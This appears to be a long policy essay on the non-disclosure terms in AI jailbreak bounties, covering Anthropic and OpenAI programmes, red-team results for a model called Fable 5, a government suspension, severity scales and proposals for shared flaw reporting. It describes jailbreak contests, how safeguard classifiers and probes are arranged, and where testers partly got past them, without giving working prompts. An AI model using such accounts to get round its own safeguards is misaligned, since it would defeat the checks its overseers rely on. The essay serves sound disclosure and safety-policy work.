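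The most serious problem is that she may have to publish a ranking she has reason to doubt. If she asks each model ten harmful questions, the published techniques might get three answers from Claude and five, six and seven from the other models, so Claude would look safest. But her March jailbreak, if it still works, might get nine from Claude. She could not report that result or warn readers that it exists. She also could not conclude that Claude is the weakest of the four, since she may not have looked as hard for an equally strong attack on the others.

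The researcher can reduce the problem by stating that her study measures only resistance to published techniques, which is accurate and reveals nothing confidential. But this limit makes the study less useful, because a developer can train its classifiers on published techniques, and a government would want to know how well the models resist new ones.

If the researcher asks Anthropic for permission and the company sees the results before it decides, it has an incentive to agree when Claude comes first and to delay when Claude comes last. Even if Anthropic decided every request fairly, readers could not confirm it. If she got no answer, she could publish the other three sets of results and leave Claude out. She could tell readers that she belongs to Anthropic's program, but on a literal reading of the terms she could not tell them that the company had refused, so they might wrongly assume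 that Claude had done badly.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a third-party assessment should disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the software that ran the tests, the methods for drawing out the model's capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. Our evaluator could disclose most of this for her September tests. She would leave out the working prompts and the harmful answers, as a careful researcher would even without an NDA.

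A trusted reviewer could normally make up for those omissions by examining the prompts in private. The NDA makes this harder because the researcher would need Anthropic's consent to show a reviewer her work from March. Otherwise, the reviewer could confirm that she had reported her September tests correctly without learning that she had a better attack.

An organization could avoid much of the trouble by having someone outside the program test Claude and write up the results. But that person could not get advice from the colleague in the program who knows Claude's safeguards best.

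### Evaluators who need approval to publish

Some outside assessors also accept secrecy in return for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gives them early versions, versions with fewer safeguards, and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. They sign NDAs, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Under one excerpt from its contracts, assessors may use their work in academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's written approval.

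Under that excerpt, confidential information includes the output of any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. An assessor's results therefore become easier to publish once the version she tested is released, though she still needs approval. Results from an early version that OpenAI never releases stay confidential. Another excerpt exempts noncommercial research that uses the publicly available version of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative", and they may come from different contracts, so an assessor may not have all of these rights.

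OpenAI points to several reports published after its review. They include work on GPT-5 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and by the security company Irregular, as well as a report on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. These reports show that approval is possible, but not what the assessors changed during the review or whether OpenAI blocked other reports.

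Independent evaluators have tried to limit this kind of control. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organizations working in the public interest, has issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party AI evaluations. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

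SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. A developer sees each report before publication and may identify confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but has "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio also removes hazardous details and tells readers whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

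That last practice would have helped the evaluator in the example. If she could tell readers that she had left out a result that affected the ranking, they would know not to rely on the ranking. Under Anthropic's published terms, she would need permission to say even that.

SecureBio has tested OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and published its own report on GPT-5.5. It has a rule against concealing unfavorable findings, but does not explain how this fits with the approval requirement in OpenAI's sample contracts. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, or OpenAI may never have asked for a change that SecureBio would refuse. Readers can't tell how firmly the rule protects against concealment without seeing the contract.

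Transluce accepts that an agreement may sometimes prevent it from following its own disclosure policy. In those cases, it promises to try in good faith to keep to the spirit of the policy and to manage disclosure in the way that best protects the public. Transluce is open about this conflict, but outsiders can't hold it to much, because a developer could demand permanent silence as a condition of access. SecureBio's rule is firmer. It will not let developers conceal bad results, so it has to turn down some contracts.

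Bounty participants have much less independence than evaluators working to AEF-1. The company chooses the questions, grades the answers against its own rubric and decides whether they can be made public. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results, and OpenAI promises that no assessor's payment depends on theirs, whereas a bounty pays only for success. Paying only for success is a sensible way to reward people for finding flaws, but it makes a bounty a poor measure of a model's safety, because someone who tries for a week and fails may never write a report. A developer that wanted to cite its bounty as evidence of strong safeguards would need to publish how many people had tried, and for how long.

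### Researchers who stay out

The most direct evidence that NDAs put people off comes from online comments. One Hacker News user, for example, was interested in the subject of the GPT-5.5 bounty but found its NDA "a lot to ask". Barton-Cooper and Gleave say only that capable red-teamers "may already be opting out". The NDA may not be the only deterrent, since users also complained that $25,000 was too little, that only one person could win it, and that applying might put them on a list of dangerous people. OpenAI doubled the award in July 2026, which weakens the complaint about money, but it kept the NDA.

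The NDA probably affects academics, journalists and independent evaluators most, because they need to publish. It matters less to professional bounty hunters, many of whom already accept similar terms on HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The program's participants may still be very good at breaking safeguards, but fewer of them would study why a whole class of attack works, and those who do are the most likely to produce general lessons for other developers.

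The companies also exclude people by selecting for experience. Anthropic said its May 2025 round was invitation-only so that it could respond to submissions "with timely feedback", which is a reasonable concern for a small team. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a proposal to let people with ability but no track record try out their methods in a test environment before a company decides whether to admit them. The environment would hold nothing sensitive, so they would not need to sign an NDA. This would widen the pool without giving newcomers the question set, but it would not help experienced researchers who object to the NDA itself.

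A researcher who does not join a bounty program remains free to publish, so the public may learn more from her than from a participant. But the developer loses early warning of the jailbreaks she finds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned of a worse outcome, in which a malicious researcher who has no well-paid, legitimate way to report a jailbreak sells it on the black market.

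Reporting a jailbreak from outside is also difficult. Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to xAI received only an automated reply. He and Gleave have often had to contact people they knew on a developer's safety team to get a finding noticed, and most researchers have no such contacts. They also tried the feedback tools in Google's products, which let users mark a response as unsafe or report a legal problem. They found no way to describe the jailbreak itself rather than a particular answer, and no assurance that anyone would act on it. Both want the system to change, and their experiences do not show how often developers respond well.

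### Permission to test without an NDA

Developers have a reasonable answer to much of this criticism. Their NDAs bind only people who sign them, and everyone else remains free to study public models and publish the results. OpenAI's exemption for noncommercial research on publicly available versions follows the same principle. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also recognized in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that researchers can attack public systems without special access. Longpre and colleagues list many weaknesses that outsiders found this way, including vulnerability to persuasion and to attacks that exploit languages with little training data.

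Researchers who can use a model don't necessarily have permission to attack it. Longpre and colleagues reviewed major developers' terms of service in 2024 and found that the terms prohibited many of the methods researchers use, including jailbreaks. A company could close the account of a researcher who broke its terms or take her to court. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't assess each case. In one case they described, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced existing work.

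Losing an account can end a researcher's other projects on the same model and may deter others from similar work. Longpre and colleagues thought that most research of this kind concentrated on a few models. One was Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account. If that pattern holds, outsiders will know least about closed models whose developers are quick to suspend people. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out researchers already deterred by the legal risk.

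They proposed two voluntary commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorized under US anti-hacking law and waive any of its own terms that forbid the work. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal when it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

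A developer might fairly object that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal mainly judges conduct afterwards, so someone who published a working prompt before the agreed date, or broke the law, would lose the protection. Universities or other trusted bodies could also approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Judging conduct afterwards works less well for biological weapons than for most other harms, because a suspension comes too late once someone has the instructions. A developer could reasonably require advance approval for biology and still let approved researchers publish.

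Longpre and colleagues also wanted someone other than the developer to decide what counts as good faith. A company that makes that decision itself can withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes.

Before the proposal was published, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought it remained unclear which activities this protected. Anthropic has changed its security bounty less. Under its current policy, it still reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher is acting in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues criticized in 2024.

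Anthropic asks people who "encounter" jailbreaks to email enough detail for the company to reproduce them. This request doesn't commit Anthropic to tolerating the testing that produced the jailbreak, and a detailed report would be written evidence that the sender had broken the usage rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that safe harbor may still not clearly apply to jailbreaks, since developers often exclude them from their security programs. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 now lets researchers report and publish without an NDA. A researcher who finds a biological jailbreak in the same model but declines the bounty's terms can report it to Anthropic only by email.

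## Whether knowledge of model weaknesses stays with developers

A developer can learn from a closed bounty which techniques beat its safeguards, how many jailbreaks succeeded and how serious they were, how long each one took to fix, and how the safeguards work under attack. Outsiders may also want to know these things. Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its 9 June launch post for those models, that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks. It may therefore also learn from people who break the safeguards without joining a bounty or reporting what they did.

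Much less travels the other way, and the amount depends on the kind of knowledge. The table uses Anthropic as the example.

| Knowledge | Other developers | Governments | Outside researchers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Through an industry sharing agreement, if Anthropic uses it | From Anthropic, or from their own testers | What others publish, or what they find themselves | What others publish |
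| Number and severity of jailbreaks | Totals that Anthropic chooses to publish | The same totals, and any private notices | Published totals | Published totals, often through the press |
| Time to fix | One public case | One public case, and any private notices | One public case | One public case |
| How the safeguards work | Published outline | Early access for testing | Published outline and their own tests | Published outline |

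### Results that developers have published

Anthropic reported on its 2024 bounty in a January 2025 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*. The company gave 183 active participants ten forbidden questions, and the full award required a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all of them. The target was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and nobody found such a jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a version that raised refusals in ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

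In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get past its classifiers on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The contest drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people cleared all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, and the company paid out $55,000. It then described in general terms which approaches had worked. The open contest therefore gave outsiders a failure to learn from and an estimate of the effort behind it. It does not prove that open contests find more weaknesses, because the closed contest tested a stricter prototype.

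The bounty figures from 2026 concern cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, covers a bounty that the company runs with Gray Swan, a firm that hosts jailbreak contests. The bounty had public and private contests, both separate from the HackerOne biology program. Contestants had to get the model to carry out offensive cyber tasks that models at the level of the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so a failed attempt pointed to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

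The card also gives results from other testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and two outside companies, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
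| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreaks for single questions, partial success on longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
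| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts. That works out to one attempt every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick retries. The private contest, the only one on Fable 5 itself, was far smaller. At the same pace, its 2,000 submissions would have taken about 20 hours. They may have taken much longer, but Anthropic gives no estimate.

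Anthropic acknowledges other limits. Contestants could not use the model through its API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Vetting and a short run also reduced the number of attempts on Fable 5. The private contest was so hard that Anthropic is continuing it as hourly-paid work to keep people engaged. Hourly pay should make the results more informative, since participants have less reason to give up after a failure.

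UK AISI got further in a few days than the contestants did. It warned that these were interim results from a shortened test and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models. But its success suggests that a bounty's result of zero depends partly on who enters and what the rules allow.

OpenAI's notices for its biology contests set out prizes and rules but do not seem to record whether anyone won. The company doubled the main award in July 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted more people to try.

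Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has a section on how well the safeguards resist attack. It reports work by contracted testers and automated attackers, but no bounty results.

### Figures that outsiders could check

Only Anthropic and Gray Swan can check the number of attempts, which the estimate of hours is based on. The most important figure, zero universal jailbreaks, also depends on what Anthropic counts as universal. The launch post describes a universal jailbreak as one that lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present", while the system card describes it as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". The biology bounty relies on a question set and a rubric that outsiders can't see. A jailbreak that worked on most but not all tasks might therefore count under one standard and not another, and readers would see only the total.

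Anthropic has a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. In its report on the ASL-3 protections, it assumes that a would-be weapon-maker needs "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once would not help that person much, but it could help someone who already knew most of the steps, and counting only universal jailbreaks misses that case.

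The September card gives a rare view of the grading. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that all 11 consisted of requests its policy allows. Six produced no working exploit, and one was a repair. In the other four, the testers got an exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic may well be right, and readers can at least follow its reasoning, which they can't do when a bounty submission is rejected.

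Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers are tempted to understate severity because they like to advertise models that have withstood outside testing. But a company that wrongly announces a zero risks embarrassment if someone posts a working jailbreak, and California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither deterrent lets readers check a particular number. In its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave translate partly as "little external input".

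Outsiders can test how Fable 5 responds to techniques that are already public. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request and passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so they can tell when the classifiers have acted. One unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful cyber requests and got no help with any of them. A university team could repeat that test unless Anthropic closed the team's accounts.

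### The Fable 5 episode

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, so its case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone rested on the added safeguards. At launch, Anthropic wrote that its external bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Anthropic did not mention that contestants had spent those hours on Opus 4.8. The system card gives the figure as "on the order of" 1,000 hours.

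Readers of the launch post could easily assume that the external red-teaming hours were spent attacking Fable 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that the company had put Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of external red-teaming. SC Media used the system card and distinguished between the public and private contests.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions, and posted screenshots. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied this was a jailbreak. A spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and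 that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had extracted dangerous content.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the logs that could settle the matter belong to the company. By 30 June, Anthropic had also broadened its use of "jailbreak" to include minor bypasses, and it put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then in that category. It did not mention Pliny by name, but the June claim might have counted as a minor jailbreak under this broader usage.

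On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

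In its 12 June account of the finding behind the order, Anthropic described "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June it named Amazon's researchers as the finders and added that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw.

The 12 June statement is also hard to reconcile with the system card. In the statement, Anthropic wrote that nobody had shown it a concerning partial jailbreak that led to a harmful result. The system card, published three days earlier, included UK AISI's finding that some jailbreaks got Fable 5 to complete several steps of malicious work. Both could be true if the UK testers obtained only what other models would also provide, but readers would need the transcripts to judge.

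The suspension gave outsiders the best public record of a fix. By the time the government lifted the order on 30 June, Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocked more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders could therefore see that the fix had taken no more than about 18 days from the order. If a bounty participant had reported the jailbreak privately, they would probably not have known when the fix started or finished.

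The public had heard that 2,000 submissions to Fable 5 in the private bounty had produced no jailbreak. That was probably accurate, but it did not prepare anyone for Amazon's finding. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify software flaws, which Anthropic treats as a borderline activity. The contests asked for offensive tasks such as building ransomware, so a contestant with the same result might have won nothing and not appeared in the totals.

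On 12 June, weeks before the new classifier was in use, Anthropic published a one-sentence outline of the Amazon method. This was fairly safe because the model was offline, and it supported the company's argument that the finding was trivial. A participant in the biology bounty who thought her finding was serious could not publish a similar sentence without the company's consent.

### How silence lowers a severity rating

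After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft adds four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total includes a discoverability score, which is zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique confidential.

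Rating publicly known jailbreaks higher makes sense as a guide to urgency, since a company with several open reports should start with the technique that strangers already have. But the same score is a poor measure of how weak a model is. A developer that requires its reporters to keep quiet lowers the ratings of jailbreaks on its own models, and publication would raise those ratings without any change to the models. Assessors may raise a rating above the calculated level, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. They could therefore correct for secrecy, though the draft does not require them to.

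In June, Anthropic reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In its September card, it instead reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5, explaining that a critical jailbreak would be easy to discover and weaponize as well as universal. A universal jailbreak that a participant had reported and kept secret might not fit that description, so the September claim, unlike the June one, could remain true even if someone had found one. There is no sign that Anthropic has received such a jailbreak, and it also reported in the card that Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

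### What gets out anyway

NDAs do not keep all jailbreak techniques inside companies. People post them on X, and researchers publish papers about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that universal jailbreaks have been found for even the most advanced models, including one that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5, spent about five days applying a published technique to the model's new safeguards. It had some success with single questions but found no universal jailbreak.

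Public techniques may become much less useful once a developer has trained against them, which could be one reason all 30 that the unnamed partner tried on Fable 5 failed. Confidential techniques are more likely to be the newest ones against the strongest safeguards. Attackers would want those most, so the same evidence also supports keeping the details private for a time.

Anthropic has voluntarily published the outline of its safeguards. For cyber requests to Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate classifier model, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks them. Anthropic also says it trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems. These details are enough for a rival to copy the general design, but they do not show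 where the system fails.

The number of jailbreaks and the time taken to fix them become public much less often than the jailbreaks themselves, so the claim that developers keep this knowledge private largely holds. Someone who posts a jailbreak on X knows only about that one. An academic can measure how often a set of techniques works but can't count the reports other people have sent to the developer. A participant knows what she submitted, and under Anthropic's biology terms she may not tell anyone even that.

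Governments are better placed than the public to learn about model weaknesses. Anthropic promised to share the jailbreaks it discovers, and offered its US partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and a chance to test new defences. These promises are voluntary, and Anthropic would normally decide first whether a jailbreak was significant enough to report. Governments may also not pass on what they learn, and the June order didn't give even Anthropic the details. But the order also showed that officials, unlike academic papers, can force a company to respond when they hear of a jailbreak from another source.

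Other developers may learn of jailbreak techniques through the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum's members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it, which suggests that outsiders can't tell now. If members share every serious jailbreak within days, the NDAs harm safety less than critics fear, but the public is no better informed.

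## Proposals for narrower confidentiality terms

The most detailed plan for changing these terms is in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 essay. They want each developer to narrow its own NDA now and an independent clearing house to take over jailbreak reports later.

### An NDA limited to prompts and harmful answers

Under the narrower NDA, a participant would have to keep full prompts and harmful model outputs confidential. She could describe her work publicly at a high level once the developer had fixed the jailbreak or a "responsible disclosure period" had run out. She could also tell government institutions about the jailbreak and, if it affected several model families, report it to the other developers.

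Each developer could make this change alone by rewriting the agreement for new participants. It could also release existing participants by notifying them, since a company can normally waive its own rights under a contract. The change would cost little money, but the developer would lose control over when the public learns that its safeguards failed.

A developer would probably want to add to the list of protected material. The list likely already covers the question set, because participants include the questions in their prompts. Feedback on unreleased classifiers is neither a prompt nor an output, so it would need its own clause. The plan also leaves open who decides whether a description is general enough. The developer could ask to see a draft, with a fixed number of days to object and a right to remove only hazardous details.

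Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not set the length of the disclosure period, though they mention software embargoes of a few months. A limit matters because the developer and the participant may disagree about what counts as a fix. Suppose the NDA set 90 days and a participant reported a jailbreak on 1 March. By 1 April the developer has a new classifier but argues that the jailbreak is not fixed because some reworded prompts still get through. That argument could delay her disclosure until 30 May at the latest. Transluce avoids the dispute by counting its 60 days from the notice to the developer.

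A fixed limit means that some descriptions will appear while the jailbreak still works, though the prompt itself would stay secret.

Developers might also respond by closing their programs. Project Zero can impose deadlines because its researchers owe the vendors nothing, but a bounty participant gets her access, test questions and award from the company whose failure she wants to describe. The company offers these voluntarily, and if it disliked the publicity, it could stop inviting outsiders and hire testers under ordinary confidentiality terms.

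Some recent decisions suggest that companies can accept publication. Anthropic takes cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without an NDA. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will by default publish reports to its main security bounty that it receives from 1 December 2026 and rewards with $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, let researchers remain anonymous and propose edits, and exempt special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. The precedent is limited because Google excludes jailbreaks from its bounties and the rule does not cover flaws that Google leaves unfixed.

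A company may still not want to be the only one whose failures become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask each developer to announce that it will join a shared severity framework if its competitors do. Developers could also promise to narrow their NDAs if their competitors do.

Legal liability is another reason for developers to resist narrower terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that in April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traced to their models. OpenAI retreated after a public backlash, and Anthropic opposed the bill throughout. The episode shows that developers worry about lawsuits, but not that this worry shapes their NDAs. A published account of a slow fix could help a plaintiff, but the plaintiff's lawyers could probably obtain the company's private bounty records during a lawsuit anyway, and a record of quick fixes would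 help the defence.

### Published grading criteria and a right of appeal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish the rubric they use to decide what counts as a severe jailbreak, in enough detail for an expert in biology or cybersecurity to apply it. Ideally, participants who disagreed with their grades could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the overruling in its published statistics, so a company that often marked down good submissions would have to explain this publicly.

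The developer would have to find and pay experts it trusts with dangerous material. In biology the rubric could also be hazardous, because an attacker might learn from it which details to ask for. A developer could publish the general criteria and show the detailed version only to the expert who hears the appeal, but participants would then have to trust that expert's reading of a document they had not seen.

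The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system for cyber jailbreaks shows what general criteria might look like. Ferreira reports that it gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, for the capability an attacker gains, the range of tasks, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The capability score matters most and limits how far the others can raise or lower the rating. The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the system before then.

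An appeal under such a system would need a fixed comparison date, because the forum measures capability gain against existing models and tools, which keep improving. If the expert compared a March jailbreak with the models and tools available in September, a developer could lower an award by taking six months to answer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demand for year-round programs is easier to meet, since both companies' biology bounties already have no closing date. But neither company appears to offer a year-round bounty for chemical, radiological or nuclear jailbreaks.

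### A clearing house for jailbreaks

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give much of this work to an independent clearing house. A researcher or ordinary user would pass an identity check, accept the narrower NDA and submit a jailbreak at any time of year. Staff would grade it against a single rubric, written with input from all the leading developers, and outside specialists would check any answers that seemed to meet the standard. The clearing house would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allowed reasonable time for a fix.

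When the embargo ended, the clearing house would help the researcher publish with credit and pay her from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how often each model had been jailbroken, how serious the jailbreaks were and how long the fixes took.

The main argument for a shared body is that one jailbreak can work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". CERT/CC already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws that affect several vendors.

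The clearing house would need more cooperation from developers than CERT/CC does. Its staff could learn which models a prompt defeated only by trying it on them, which the developers' terms of use may forbid. It would also need their money. Matching OpenAI's $50,000 award for a hundred universal jailbreaks would cost $5 million, before staff pay, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's figures suggest that a hundred is realistic. However, it would not need a developer's consent to send it a warning or to publish a date and a severity grade, so it could do both for a company that refused to join, as long as it did not depend on that company for permission or funds.

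The most serious objection is that the clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks. Each developer already has such a collection for its own models, but a shared one would include prompts that work on several models, along with the dangerous answers that specialists had checked. A single break-in could expose all of them. Notifying all developers at once would also give more people access to each prompt, including people at the developer with the weakest security.

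The clearing house could reduce this risk by deleting answers after grading and deleting prompts once every affected developer had dealt with them. It could still produce its statistics from dates and grades. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that it host shared datasets for training classifiers, which would have to include many of the prompts, some of which may still work on downloaded models. It would be safer for the clearing house to pass the prompts on and let each developer store its own training data.

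Vetting would also take time and money. Checking identities makes sense before the clearing house gives someone access, a question set or an award, but less sense before it accepts a report, because the sender already has the jailbreak and turning her away would keep the developers from learning about it. The clearing house could accept anonymous reports and check identities only before it paid.

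Open submission would mean more reports to sort. Google's bounty receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, partly because AI agents now write some of them. One reason Google excludes jailbreaks is that duplicates would be even harder to sort.

### The British agencies' principles

In September 2025 two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI, advised developers on running these programs. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as a way to adapt software disclosure to AI safeguards. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the advice covers both bounties and disclosure programs for "safeguard bypasses". It draws partly on UK AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan contest.

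Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles. A program should have a clearly defined scope, so participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its system and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing a conversation.

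A developer can follow this advice on its own if it has the staff. The two agencies warned that sorting and managing reports could take considerable effort, and that a developer without mature security and disclosure processes might mishandle them. Their warning supports starting small, as Bugcrowd's founder also advised.

The agencies broadly welcomed programs that take reports from outsiders, but they listed how public and open those programs should be as a question for further research. The magazine's headline could give the impression that they want findings published. The agencies also left open how to handle attacks that transfer between models. They therefore don't support either side of the argument over NDAs. Two of the principles would still help participants. A clear scope would make a rejection easier to challenge, and a unique identifier would let a researcher refer publicly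 to a report without revealing its contents.

### One report for several recipients

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors announced in March 2025, makes a broader proposal that covers every kind of flaw in general-purpose AI. It mainly concerns people who have no contract with the developer. A researcher would fill in a standard report that identified the system, described the flaw and how to reproduce it, and named the policies it broke. For harmful output, the report would ideally include how often the model produced it.

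Developers would offer a way to report anonymously, publish a disclosure policy and grant a legal safe harbor, which Longpre and others had already proposed in 2024. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to the companies and agencies concerned and, after a delay, to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center rather than the developer would set the length of the delay, and it would help handle developers' requests for more time.

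The authors included people affiliated with Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, though authorship does not commit their employers. HackerOne (2026) has since urged the British government to promote legal protection for good-faith AI research "conducted within established program parameters". That condition would probably exclude a bounty participant who broke a broad NDA.

FLARE-AI, a free tool for reporting AI flaws, puts part of the 2025 proposal into practice. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organizations, but only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both.

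FLARE-AI users first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. They then fill in a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The tool produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients, but users decide who gets it and can also download it and send it themselves. They can state when they plan to publish, a question most existing forms omit.

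Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes what happens when a researcher reports a jailbreak to CERT/CC. The report enters the platform CERT/CC uses for software flaws. Specialists review it and, if they think disclosure is warranted, arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. CERT/CC can also issue a public note, but it is unclear whether it would apply its 45-day limit to a universal jailbreak.

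The tool needs less agreement than a clearing house because recipients only have to accept reports. When it was released on 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally, partly because a central collection would attract attackers. Each recipient still gets a copy, so a working prompt sent to eight organizations could leak from any of them. The design calls for developers to receive full technical details and for incident databases to receive only the public information. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that small developers may lack the resources to use the reports, and that the tool does not settle researchers' liability.

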